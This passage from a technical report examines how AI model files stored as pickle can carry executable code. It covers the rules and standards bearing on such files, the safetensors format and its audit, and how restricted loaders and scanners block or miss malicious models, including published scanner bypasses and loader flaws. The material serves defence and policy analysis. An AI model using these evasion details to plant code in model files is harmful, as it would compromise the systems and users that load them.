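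Most of the guide is advice on choosing controls. Its priorities for AI development do not include a file format, but two of the SP 800-53 controls listed there could apply to pickle.

SC-18(4) is meant to prevent "mobile code" from running automatically. Mobile code is software that arrives from another system and runs without the recipient deliberately installing or starting it. Code hidden in a pickle file fits this description well, because the recipient only meant to load a model. But the usual examples of mobile code are scripts in web pages, so an assessor may not think of model files.

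CM-7(8) restricts binary or machine-executable code from sources that offer little or no warranty or do not provide the source code. Many open models come without a warranty. A supplier could argue that the control does not cover pickle instructions, because Python has to interpret them and the processor does not run them directly.

The department's authorisation process may put more pressure on suppliers than either control. Every system needs official approval before it operates. A model does not need separate approval, but staff must assess its security and add the results to the file for the system that hosts it. The evidence should include the model's origin and scan results.

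If testing leaves a high or critical problem that nobody can fix, the official must refuse approval or justify the decision in writing. A scanner's warning about a pickle file could therefore lead to a formal decision even though the guide does not mention pickle.

Congress has also required the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cyber security, which must address several threats, including model serialisation attacks. Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, set a deadline of 180 days, which fell in mid-June 2026. Section 1513 calls for an AI security framework that the department would build into its contracting rules.

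Neither section names a format. Both place their duties on the department, so a contractor has to change its files only if the resulting policy or a contract requires it. The law does make it harder for the department to ignore the problem, because a policy that left out serialisation attacks would not meet section 1512.

### The United Kingdom's code and the ETSI standards

The UK government published its voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025. The code is mainly for developers, who create or adapt AI models, and system operators, who put them into use.

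One provision of the code fits pickle files well, although the code does not name a file format. Operators using models or components that are "not well-documented or secured" must be able to justify the decision in writing, for example because no other supplier exists. They must also assess the risk, add protective measures and share the documentation with end-users.

A company that follows the code could therefore keep a pickle file, but it might have to tell its customers why. Many would probably rather convert the file than write that explanation. But the provision does not define "secured", so a company could argue that a pickle file is secured if it has been signed and scanned.

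The government also commissioned a guide with practical examples, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*. In one example, a software company builds a fraud detection system on a model it did not train. The company scans such models and tests them for serialisation attacks. It then finds a model on a public hub that raises fewer false alarms than any other but has no documentation. Before using this model, the company scans it again for serialisation attacks, tests how well it withstands manipulation, and tries it on low-risk cases.

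The company would need to scan the file first and do the early testing on an isolated machine, because starting with low-risk cases limits the harm from bad answers but not from code that runs when the model is loaded. The steps in this example do not include converting the model to a safe format, though Sotiropoulos says organisations can meet the code of practice in other ways.

The code became the basis for a technical specification from ETSI, a European standards organisation. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223), published in April 2025, contains the same provision on poorly secured models and does not name a file format. It also requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, so that recipients can check that the files are authentic.

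In December 2025 ETSI adopted a new version of the specification as a full European Standard, EN 304 223. Like the specification, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has thirteen principles, including one on securing the supply chain. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. ETSI (2026) announced it in January as a set of baseline requirements covering the whole life of an AI system. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* also traces it to guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

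The word "shall" in an ETSI standard marks something an organisation must do to conform, but conforming is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Research systems that nobody intends to deploy fall outside the standard. A university group could therefore keep its experimental checkpoints in pickle files, but the standard would apply if the group later used one in a public service.

A customer that wants proof of conformity can use the companion document TS 104 216, which explains how to evaluate a system against the standard. The standard sets no test for file formats, so two assessors could still reach different conclusions about the same pickle file.

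### The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act are EU regulations, so they bind companies without national legislation. Neither has a rule on model file formats.

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many systems that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this must include protection against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components.

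The wording of Article 15 fits some pickle attacks better than others. A Sleepy Pickle attack, which changes the model's weights during loading, clearly alters the system's outputs. A pickle file that steals passwords without changing the model is harder to fit under the article, although it may do the victim more harm.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date Article 15 would start to apply to most high-risk systems. The date was 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The 2024 dates may therefore be out of date, and providers can check the current consolidated text for their deadlines.

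The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Several of these could affect a product that contains a pickle file:

- Manufacturers must design products to limit their attack surface.
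- They must protect programs, data and settings against unauthorised changes.
- They must not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities.
- They must take care that components from other suppliers do not weaken the product's security.

The last duty also covers free and open-source components. If a company builds a volunteer's model into a security camera, the company must check the model. The volunteer generally has no such duty if they published the model for free and outside any business.

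A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can also count as meeting the cyber security requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. For such a system, the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to limit the attack surface may matter more than anything in the AI Act.

ETSI's standard does not determine what either law requires. A company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. ETSI lists the AI Act only as background reading. A company could still use its work under ETSI's standard as evidence that it took care.

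| Text | Closest passage to model files | Who must or should follow it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A | Consider secure serialisation | Federal agencies, as a guideline; others voluntarily | July 2024 |
| NIST overlays for AI | Restrict inputs to approved formats (title only) | Nobody yet | Outline of January 2026 |
| Defense Department guide | Prevent automatic execution of mobile code | The department and contractors running its systems, as tailoring guidance | July 2025 |
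| Defence authorisation act, section 1512 | Policy must address serialisation attacks | The Secretary of Defense | Policy due June 2026 |
| UK code | Justify the use of poorly secured models | Developers and operators, voluntarily | January 2025 |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Justify the use of poorly secured models | Organisations that choose or have agreed to conform | April 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resist attempts to exploit vulnerabilities | Providers of high-risk AI systems | August 2026 in the 2024 text; delay proposed |
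| Cyber Resilience Act | Limit the attack surface | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Mostly December 2027 |

### Can a general duty rule out pickle?

Suppose a company sells fraud detection software to banks and stores its model with joblib, which uses pickle. If a bank objects that the file breaches the company's general security duties, the strength of the objection depends on which duty the bank cites.

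It is hard to confirm that every function a pickle file calls is harmless. The bank could therefore reasonably argue that, in practice, the company can meet a duty to verify components only by using another format.

The company can answer that it trained the model itself, signed the file and scanned it. If the duty covers only integrity and origin, that is probably enough. The answer is weaker under SP 800-218A, in which Booth and colleagues also recommend verifying a model's security.

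A duty to resist tampering is a weaker basis for banning pickle files, because it requires the company to protect a model file whatever its format. A safetensors file is just as easy to alter, and the usual protection for both is a signature and strict control over who can write to the folder. Tampering with a pickle file can do more harm, though, because an attacker who changes a few instructions can take over the server.

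The bank's best argument is the duty to limit the attack surface, which is also the reason the Australian Signals Directorate gives for its rule on model file formats. A fraud model only needs to deliver numbers and a description of its structure, so the ability to call any Python function adds risk without adding anything the customer wants.

ETSI comes close to this reasoning in a provision on "superfluous functionalities", which requires developers to manage the risk when extra functions make a model less secure. Its example is a model that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images, in a system that uses only one. The provision seems to be about what a model can do, so applying it to the file format would stretch its meaning.

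Even the argument from attack surface is weaker for some products, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to limit attack surface, not eliminate it, and ties their duties to an assessment of the product's risks. If the software loads only one file, checks its signature first and never accepts models from customers, an attacker has little chance to exploit pickle. The argument is much stronger against a product that lets customers load models from a public hub.

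The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities leads to a similar distinction. Pickle's ability to call functions is a documented feature, so the company could argue that using pickle is not in itself a vulnerability. But security specialists have long treated the unsafe loading of untrusted data as a vulnerability, and that includes loading pickle files from strangers without restriction.

These readings may become stricter. In meeting the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, providers must take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, and France's ANSSI already describes safetensors as a state-of-the-art format. A regulator could cite that advice against a company that still distributes a language model as a pickle file. The argument would be weaker for an old scikit-learn model, because safetensors is not a ready replacement there.

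### Naming a format or stating an outcome

A rule that names formats is easy to follow. If it forbids pickle and allows safetensors, an engineer who isn't a security specialist can check most models in minutes. A buyer can put the same words into a contract, and the supplier would struggle to dispute their meaning.

Any list of formats will have gaps, and ANSSI's does not cover joblib, Keras or GGUF files. A format's security can also change, as the Keras flaws of 2025 showed. Advice written before PyTorch 2.6 no longer describes how PyTorch loads files by default.

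Formal standards are slow to reflect such changes. ETSI's requirements appeared as a technical specification in April 2025, and the deadline for national bodies to adopt the European Standard came 17 months later. Broad principles can still apply after that delay, but a list of approved formats might already need correcting.

Standards bodies may also hesitate to favour particular technologies. ETSI states that its documents do not recommend products or vendors, and NIST warns that identifying a product does not mean endorsing it. Safetensors is open to anyone, but it began at one company, Hugging Face. A rule that allowed only safetensors could discourage people from using a better format that someone else develops later.

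A rule that states an outcome avoids these problems. A duty to prevent untrusted code from running covers pickle, joblib and formats that do not exist yet. It can also cover a harmful script in the same repository, which a rule about weight files would not. It lets an organisation with an unusual model find its own way to comply.

The drawback is that every organisation has to work out what the duty means. A large bank can pay specialists to study its model files, but a small company may not realise that loading a file can run code. Protection is also uneven because organisations can choose their own methods. One company might convert all its models to safetensors while another relies on a fallible scanner, and both could report that they had dealt with serialisation attacks.

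Australia's control ISM-2072 takes a middle course by describing a property that the format must have. This works well for pickle because the danger has a precise technical cause. An expert can test a new format against the description without waiting for a new edition of the manual. It would not work for a backdoor in a model's weights, because no property of the file distinguishes a poisoned model from a sound one. A general duty to test and monitor models is more realistic for that risk.

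A rule that describes a property doesn't give non-specialists a list of formats that have it, but the list can go in separate guidance that is easier to update. ETSI already publishes its practical examples in a separate report, TR 104 128. NIST is considering something similar for SP 800-218A, with one-sentence examples of how to carry out each task. An example naming safetensors beside the suggestion on serialisation would give developers a specific format to use, and NIST could replace the example later without rewriting the practice.

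## Which file formats cannot carry code?

A safetensors file holds only numbers and a text header, so it clearly meets a rule requiring a non-executable format. GGUF comes close, and ONNX and ordinary NumPy arrays arguably qualify. Pickle-based checkpoints, TorchScript, SavedModel and full Keras models fail because they can contain code or operations that write to disk.

### An 88-byte safetensors file

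*Crate safetensors*, Hugging Face's documentation for the library that defines the safetensors format, describes a file with three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The tensors' numbers fill the rest of the file.

Suppose a model has one tensor, named "w", with two rows and two columns. It holds the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 32-bit floats, which take four bytes each. The header is 57 characters long:

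```json
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

The two offsets mean that the tensor starts at byte 0 of the data and ends just before byte 16. When the library saves the file, it adds seven spaces to bring the header to 64 bytes. The whole file then takes 8 + 64 + 16 = 88 bytes:

| Bytes | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | Header length: 64, which is 40 in hexadecimal |
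| 8 to 64 | The 57 characters above | Description of the tensor |
| 65 to 71 | Seven spaces | Padding |
| 72 to 75 | 00 00 80 3F | 1 |
| 76 to 79 | 00 00 00 40 | 2 |
| 80 to 83 | 00 00 40 40 | 3 |
| 84 to 87 | 00 00 80 40 | 4 |

The specification makes the padding optional. The source file that handles reading and writing, *tensor.rs*, pads every header it writes to a multiple of eight bytes, but it also reads headers of other lengths. An 81-byte version of the example without the spaces would also be valid, so a compliance check should not reject it.

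Padding can make loading faster, because computers handle numbers more easily when they start at regular positions. In *model.safetensors file's tensors are all odd aligned*, iankronquist found that one published model's 38,613-byte header left every tensor at an odd position.

Nothing in the header names a function for the loader to call. The library recognises twenty value types, all numbers or true/false values. It has no type for Python objects, the type that allows a NumPy file to contain a pickle. The header may also contain free-form notes, but only as text.

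The layout also lets an engineer list the tensors in a 15 GB model without downloading the whole file. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how to do this by fetching only the first eight bytes and then the header over the web.

### What the library checks

Before it returns any tensors, the library checks that:

- the header is no longer than 100,000,000 bytes and fits inside the file
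- the header is valid text and valid JSON
- each tensor starts exactly where the one before it ended, with no gap or overlap
- each tensor's length matches its shape and number type
- the last tensor ends at the last byte of the file.

In the example, four 32-bit numbers take up 16 bytes, which matches the offsets. If the file had one extra byte at the end, the library would refuse it.

The limit on the header's size stops an attacker from tying up a computer with an enormous piece of JSON. The ban on overlaps stops the loaded tensors from taking up more memory than the size of the file.

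The specification requires a header to begin with an opening brace, but the library does not enforce this rule because its developers have left the check commented out. The library also does not check the numbers in a tensor, which may include infinities or "not a number" values. Neither gap lets a file run code, though a program that expects ordinary numbers could malfunction.

### The 2023 security audit

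Hugging Face, together with EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, and the company Stability AI, commissioned an audit of the safetensors library. Two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week on it in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings. They rated three as medium severity, three as low and three as informational, and could not determine the severity of the last.

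The audit's main finding was that the safetensors library accepted extra data after the last tensor. An attacker could use this to make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. One program might load it as a harmless safetensors model while another loaded it as a Keras model with a backdoor. To demonstrate this, the auditors published their report as a PDF that was also a zip archive of example polyglots. The developers added the check on the last byte of the file to fix the problem.

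Another finding was that programs differ in how they handle headers that list the same tensor name twice. Hugging Face's library rejects them, but Python's JSON reader keeps the last entry and a popular reader for the Go language keeps the first. The same file could therefore produce different weights in different programs. The specification now forbids duplicate names, with a warning that some readers may ignore the rule.

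EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* announced that the auditors had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is a fair description of the format, but the audit's finding of undetermined severity concerned the risk of arbitrary code execution in a script that came with the library. The script loaded PyTorch files without restriction to convert them to safetensors. The developers added a warning and a request for confirmation.

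By the end of April 2023 Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. It left the tenth, about empty tensors, unresolved because PyTorch produces them and banning them would have broken existing models. The auditors also wanted a version number and an identifying mark at the start of each file and, in the long term, a replacement for JSON, but the current format includes none of these changes.

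The week-long audit covered only one version of the library, so it cannot guarantee that later versions are safe. The library has since gained features such as support for numbers smaller than a byte, but it is still small enough to audit again. Hugging Face compares its roughly 400 lines of code with 210,000 for HDF5, a general scientific data format that Keras uses. The 400-line figure looks out of date, since *tensor.rs* alone has nearly 900 lines before its tests, but the library is still far smaller than HDF5.

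### GGUF and its chat template

People mostly use GGUF to run language models on their own computers. The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, puts everything needed to load a model in a single file. The file begins with identifying letters ("GGUF") and a version number, the two things the auditors wanted added to safetensors. The rest of the file contains the settings, a list of tensors and the tensors' values, which are often compressed.

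Each setting in a GGUF file is a number, a true/false value, a piece of text or a list of these. The file gives the architecture only as a name, such as "llama", and the program that opens it must already have the code for that architecture. The specification mentions storing the model's calculation in the file only as a possible future extension. If the developers add it, anyone who has approved GGUF will need to review the format again.

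The chat template is the only part of a GGUF file that resembles code. It is text that specifies how to arrange a conversation before passing it to the model. Templates are written in Jinja, which has loops and conditions, so a template is a small program that the loading software runs. A GGUF file without a template clearly meets a rule that requires a non-executable format. Whether a file with a template meets the rule depends on whether the rule covers template languages, and the practical risk depends on how tightly the software restricts what the template can do.

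Switching to safetensors would not remove this problem. A chat model in that format usually has the same template in a text file alongside the weights, which a rule about weight files does not cover.

### Formats that store a calculation

ONNX is an open format for moving models between frameworks. It stores the weights together with a graph of the operations that use them. The standard operations do mathematics, choose between branches and repeat steps, but none of them opens a file or starts a program. If developers add a custom operation, the file holds only its name, and the recipient has to install the code separately.

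Strictly speaking, software executes an ONNX graph, so the objection to calling SavedModel non-executable applies to ONNX too. Unlike ONNX, however, TensorFlow has operations that read and write files. ONNX therefore complies unless the rule bans every stored calculation as well as arbitrary code. The wording of ISM-2072 favours the narrower ban, as does the joint guidance of March 2026, which accepts "immutable graph" formats.

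ONNX encodes its files with Protocol Buffers, which limits them to 2 GB, so larger models keep their weights in a separate file. According to mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files*, the data in a safetensors file has a layout that ONNX can use directly. A developer could therefore keep the graph in ONNX and the weights in safetensors.

PyTorch's own formats are harder to defend as code-free. A TorchScript archive contains the model's methods as code, so it fails. PyTorch's developers now steer users towards torch.export, which saves a fixed graph of PyTorch operations, similar to an ONNX graph, in a file ending in .pt2. However, early versions stored the weights inside the archive as ordinary pickle-based files. PyTorch also uses the .pt2 ending for packages of compiled machine code, which plainly fail, so an assessor has to open a .pt2 file to find out which kind it is. ExecuTorch, PyTorch's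 system for phones, uses .pte files, which hold a program for its own small runtime.

A .keras file is a zip archive with a JSON description of the layers and an HDF5 file of weights. The description can include Python bytecode, so a .keras file can carry code. Keras can also save the weights alone in an HDF5 file that contains only numbers and labels.

### The formats compared

Published lists differ on which formats are safe. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) includes ONNX, NumPy and HDF5 among the formats open to injected code. An older edition of Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* rates those three and SavedModel as safe, though its author calls the comparison "very personal and probably biased".

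Neither list would work as a compliance rule. Hugging Face's list understates the risk of SavedModel, while the other overstates the risk of ONNX, which has no standard place for a Python function. NumPy and HDF5 files can be safe or unsafe depending on their contents.

The verdicts below are interpretations of a rule like ISM-2072, not official rulings:

| Format | What it stores | Code or custom operations | Non-executable rule |
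|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Tensors and text notes | None | Plainly meets |
| GGUF | Tensors, settings, tokeniser | Chat template in Jinja | Plainly meets without a template, arguably with one |
| NumPy (.npy, .npz) | Arrays | Pickle, in object arrays only | Arguably meets if every array is plain |
| HDF5, weights only | Arrays and labels | None in Keras weight files | Arguably meets, because other HDF5 files can hold code |
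| ONNX | Weights and a graph | Custom operations, by name only | Arguably meets |
| Skops | Objects described in JSON, and arrays | Names of types and functions | Arguable at best |
| PyTorch export (.pt2) | Weights and a graph | Custom operations; sometimes pickle or machine code | Arguable for a graph without pickle; compiled packages fail |
| Keras (.keras, full .h5) | Layers and weights | Python bytecode | Fails |
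| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph | Operations that read and write files | Fails on the likeliest reading |
| TorchScript | Weights and methods | Model code | Plainly fails |
| Pickle, joblib, dill, PyTorch checkpoints | Almost any Python object | Calls to any function | Plainly fails |

An organisation that wants a short list of approved formats could allow safetensors and GGUF outright, and ONNX for models that need a stored graph. It could then require a justification for any other format.

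### What a weights-only file leaves out

A safetensors file leaves out the model's architecture, so a model with custom layers also needs Python files from its developer, and somebody has to review those separately.

Unfinished training runs are also awkward to save without pickle. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two extra numbers for every weight, which comes to 64 GB for a model with eight billion weights at four bytes per number. These numbers are stored as tensors, so they fit in a safetensors file. But a checkpoint also records things like the learning schedule and the state of the random number generator, often in nested Python structures. A team that stops using pickle has to write code to flatten those structures and rebuild them.

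Some models use one tensor in two places, for example to read words in and to write them out. Pickle preserves this sharing. Safetensors does not allow two names to point to the same bytes, so the saving program must either store the tensor twice or drop one name and rely on the loading program to restore the link.

Classical models are the hardest to store in formats that cannot carry code. Some are simple: a linear model from scikit-learn is little more than a list of coefficients, which can easily go in a safetensors file. But the hundreds of decision trees in a random forest don't fit naturally into a table of tensors, and neither does the dictionary of words that a text classifier may depend on.

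Skops, an alternative to pickle, describes a scikit-learn model's objects in JSON, stores the arrays separately and puts everything in a zip archive. When loading a file, it rebuilds only the types it already trusts or that the user has approved, and the user can list the unfamiliar types beforehand. This is much safer than an ordinary pickle. However, the protection comes from the loader's list of trusted types, and Digregorio and colleagues found that text in a Skops file can behave like code. A strict assessor could therefore reject Skops under a rule about the format.

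The hospital with a scikit-learn model for predicting readmissions might do better with ONNX, which has converters for many common scikit-learn models. Staff could use the converted file to make predictions, but they would still need the original Python objects to continue working on the model.

### How far safetensors has spread

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. Within six days, one contributor to the project had added safetensors versions of two well-known language models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but other developers were slower to adopt the format.

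Casey and colleagues looked at 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that were older than safetensors but still active in 2024. By August 2024, 418 commits (recorded changes) had added safetensors files. Of these, 95.7% were accepted proposals from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. PyTorch's pickle-based format was still the most common every year up to 2024.

Of the repositories that adopted safetensors, 98.7% also kept their old PyTorch files, so a repository with a safetensors file may still contain pickle. An organisation that downloads the whole repository will probably store both formats and so breach ISM-2072.

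The conversion tool had proposed changes to 35,094 repositories. Owners accepted 13.9% of the proposals and left 83.5% unanswered, although the acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024. Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may not trust the tool or the format. It is at least as likely that many owners never looked at the proposals, because anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model.

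The few owners who discussed the proposals mostly wanted to confirm that the converted model still worked. Some reported files that failed to load or models that performed worse. Safetensors stores weights unchanged, so mistakes in the conversion, such as a lost link between shared tensors, are a more plausible cause than damage from the format, a possibility Casey and colleagues raise.

One developer argued that the point of switching was faster loading rather than "precaution". Hugging Face reports that the format cut the time to load BLOOM, a very large language model, onto eight processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds. Faster loading has probably encouraged adoption of the format more than any government rule has, because users notice the benefit every time they load a model.

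Software defaults also affected which format people used. In November 2023, Hugging Face's Transformers library began saving models as safetensors unless the user chose otherwise. Most of the safetensors files that people added to the 1,032 repositories without the conversion tool date from after that month. PyTorch's save command still produces a pickle-based file.

Estimates of safetensors' share depend heavily on which models are counted. In the 2024 scan by Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 41% of model files were safetensors. Ohayon and colleagues' 2026 upload figures also work out to 41%, but only of pickle-based and safetensors files combined. Pickle was much rarer in the recent, popular repositories that Qin and colleagues examined. All three studies count files or repositories, so they do not measure safetensors' share of downloads.

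On 8 April 2026 safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which belongs to the non-profit Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, while two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work. The format did not change. The move weakens the objection that official rules naming safetensors favour a format controlled by a single company.

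The maintainers of safetensors are also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch could save models in the format. If that became the default, even researchers who had never heard of a format rule would comply with it, at least for their weights.

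## Is a pickle file acceptable if it is scanned or loaded with restrictions?

A restricted loader makes a pickle file much safer to open. In one comparison, PyTorch's loader blocked all 84 malicious files, while scanners caught fewer. Both methods have had serious flaws, so organisations should convert pickle files to a safer format when they can.

### How PyTorch's restricted loader works

PyTorch's restricted loader checks the name in each GLOBAL instruction against a list of permitted functions and types, and stops with an error if the name is not on the list.

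Qin and colleagues reuse this permission list in their scanner. The list includes a few basic Python types, such as sets and ordered dictionaries, and many PyTorch types that describe a tensor's number format, shape or location in the computer. None of these can open a file or start a program. Users can add other names to the list, but they must check for themselves whether each one is safe.

PyTorch introduced the `weights_only` setting in version 1.13, in late 2022, but users had to switch it on. Version 2.6, released in 2025, turned it on by default.

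Some libraries switch off PyTorch's restricted loading. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so because its models need functions that are not on the list of allowed functions. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit also switches it off. An organisation with the newest version of PyTorch may therefore still be loading pickle files without this protection, and its engineers need to check how each library calls the loader.

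### Two flaws in the restricted loader

Researchers have found at least two serious flaws in the restricted loader. The severity scores use the same ten-point scale:

| Flaw | Published | Versions affected | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | 18 April 2025 | 2.5.1 and earlier | 2.6.0 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-24747 | 27 January 2026 | All before 2.10.0 | 2.10.0 | 8.8 |

The first flaw let a malicious file run commands even with `weights_only` turned on, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cyber security institute's database. It mainly affected users who had turned the setting on for safety. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, an advisory in a database of open-source flaws, notes that PyTorch's own documentation had treated the setting as safe. The developers of vLLM, for example, had turned it on to fix an earlier flaw in their software. Corgea's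 *CVE-2025-24357* reports that this fix did not work with PyTorch versions before 2.6.0.

The second is the memory flaw in GitHub's January 2026 advisory. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the loader did not properly check that certain instructions applied to the right kind of object, or that a tensor's stated size matched its data. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the entry in the US vulnerability database, confirms that version 2.10.0 fixes the flaw.

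A stricter permission list would not have prevented the second flaw, because the fault was in how the loader carried out instructions. The safetensors library also has to compare each tensor's size with its data, but it has no instructions to carry out. Pickle has 68 instructions, so developers of a pickle loader have many more chances to make a mistake.

### Which models the loader refuses

The restricted loader also refuses some harmless models. *PickleBall*, a study by researchers from Columbia University and elsewhere, examined 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only as pickle files. In 219 of the repositories examined (15.4%), at least one file used a function or type that the loader refuses by default. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

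This result is a share of repositories, although Ohayon and colleagues cite it as 15% of files, and some of the 219 may also contain files that load normally. Only 36 functions and types caused all the refusals. Many came from common libraries such as NumPy and Transformers, so a slightly longer permission list might admit many of the models. But each addition would have to be safe even in a file written by an attacker.

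### A permission list for each library

The researchers also built PickleBall, a tool that writes a separate permission list for each library. For example, a model made with an image-recognition library should need only the functions that the library uses to rebuild its own models.

The user tells PickleBall which library and type of model to expect. The tool then analyses the library's source code without running it:

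1. It starts with the class that defines the model.
2. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns. Otherwise, it permits the class itself.
3. It looks up the classes of the object's parts, or of the function's arguments, and treats them in the same way.
4. It stops when it finds no new classes.

PickleBall produces a list of names that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call. For the flair library, it permitted 1,186 imports and 62 calls.

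A replacement for Python's pickle loader then enforces both lists. If a file refers to an item that is not permitted, the loader inserts an empty placeholder and reports an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder. A model can therefore still load when the item is just a leftover from training.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier studies had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader both blocked all 84 malicious models. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), while PyTorch's loader loaded 157 (62.3%).

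PyTorch's loader accepted every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four, which were flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. The setting may therefore work for all of an organisation's models or for none, depending on which libraries it uses. The 62.3% figure is not a typical success rate, because the researchers deliberately chose libraries that define their own types of model.

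PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models but only 19 of the 63 YOLO models. Most of the YOLO failures occurred because the files referred to the library's functions by inconsistent names.

PickleBall usually takes about 14 seconds to write a list, and it slows loading by less than 3% on average. But the researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them, and users need a new list whenever a library changes its models. An attacker might also be able to do harm by combining permitted functions, though the researchers knew of no such attack.

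All 84 malicious models tried to call functions that a normal model doesn't need. The perfect scores therefore don't show that either loader can withstand an attack on a flaw in its own code, such as the 2026 memory flaw.

### Why a block list is never complete

Scanners inspect a file without loading it. Most compare the functions it names with a block list of dangerous ones, while others use a list of permitted functions or a detector trained on examples. *Beyond F1* (2026), an evaluation of scanners, distinguishes them from tools like PickleBall, which enforce their rules during loading. A scanner only produces a warning, and the user can still load the file.

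A pickle file can name any function on the recipient's computer, so a block list has to cover every dangerous function in Python and in every library a recipient might have installed. It also has to cover harmless-looking functions that call a dangerous one internally, and a new version of any library may add more.

Trail of Bits considers a complete block list impossible in practice. To test the scanners on Hugging Face, the firm uploaded a pickle file that could replace the intended model with another from the internet. The scanners did not detect it.

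Liu and colleagues searched Python's standard library and three common packages for functions that an attacker could misuse, and found 133. They built a test pickle around each one and gave the pickles to four scanners. The best scanner, an online service from Protect AI, missed 89% of the pickles, and the other three missed almost all of them.

Their software, combined with a language model, found 104 of the 133 functions and automatically wrote working tests for them. Attackers could automate the search the same way, while the developers of a block list have to find each function before they can add it.

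Liu and colleagues were looking for functions that scanners might overlook, so their 89% figure is not the share of real attacks that scanners miss. Attackers have mostly used familiar functions so far. In the PickleBall test, Protect AI's free scanner, ModelScan, missed nine of the 84 malicious models (10.7%). Five of those nine used functions that were not on its block list.

### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

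A scanner also has to find the pickle before it can check it. Model files can be compressed or contain nested archives, and each framework unpacks them in its own way. Liu and colleagues identified 22 routes that five frameworks can take to reach a pickle inside a model file. They put an easily recognised command in the pickle for each route, and all four scanners missed it on 19 of them.

Liu and colleagues also found nine ways to make scanning software stop with an error, seven of which worked against all four scanners. The models that ReversingLabs found in 2025 had exposed the same kind of weakness. An organisation should therefore treat a scan that ends in an error as a failed check.

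A restricted loader largely avoids this problem because it checks each instruction as it runs. Ohayon and colleagues argue instead that scanning is safer because it never runs the file. That is true of the scan itself, but people scan a model because they intend to load it. If the scanner misses hidden code and the program then uses an ordinary loader, nothing stops that code from running.

Some companies fixed their software after Liu and colleagues reported the problems, so the results describe versions from 2025. NVIDIA closed one route in NeMo but postponed work on another for a year. It accepted the problem was real but wrote that "we are currently unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable".

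### The record of PickleScan

PickleScan is a free scanner that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files. In 2025, the security firm Sonatype reported four flaws that could let malicious files escape detection, and version 0.0.23 fixed the last of them. Liu and colleagues tested version 0.0.26, which includes those fixes.

JFrog then found three more PickleScan flaws, which it rated critical in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). According to SC Media, the flaws were in how the tool identified file types, handled damaged archives and applied its block list. MITRE's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), the official record for one of them, shows that it affected versions up to 0.0.30 and was fixed in 0.0.31.

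In March 2026, a single omission from PickleScan's block list made it possible to bypass the entire list. The missing entry was a function in Python's standard library that could give a pickle access to any blocked function, according to OSV's *GHSA-vvpj-8cmc-gx39* (2026). The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 10, the maximum, and Averlon's *CVE-2026-3490* lists all versions before 1.0.4 as affected.

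Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25456 · Pypi · Picklescan*, which describes another gap in PickleScan's list of blocked functions, argues that people can discover dangerous functions faster than developers can block them. It recommends using a list of allowed functions instead and treating every unknown function as dangerous. PickleScan labelled unknown functions "suspicious" but did not count them as problems.

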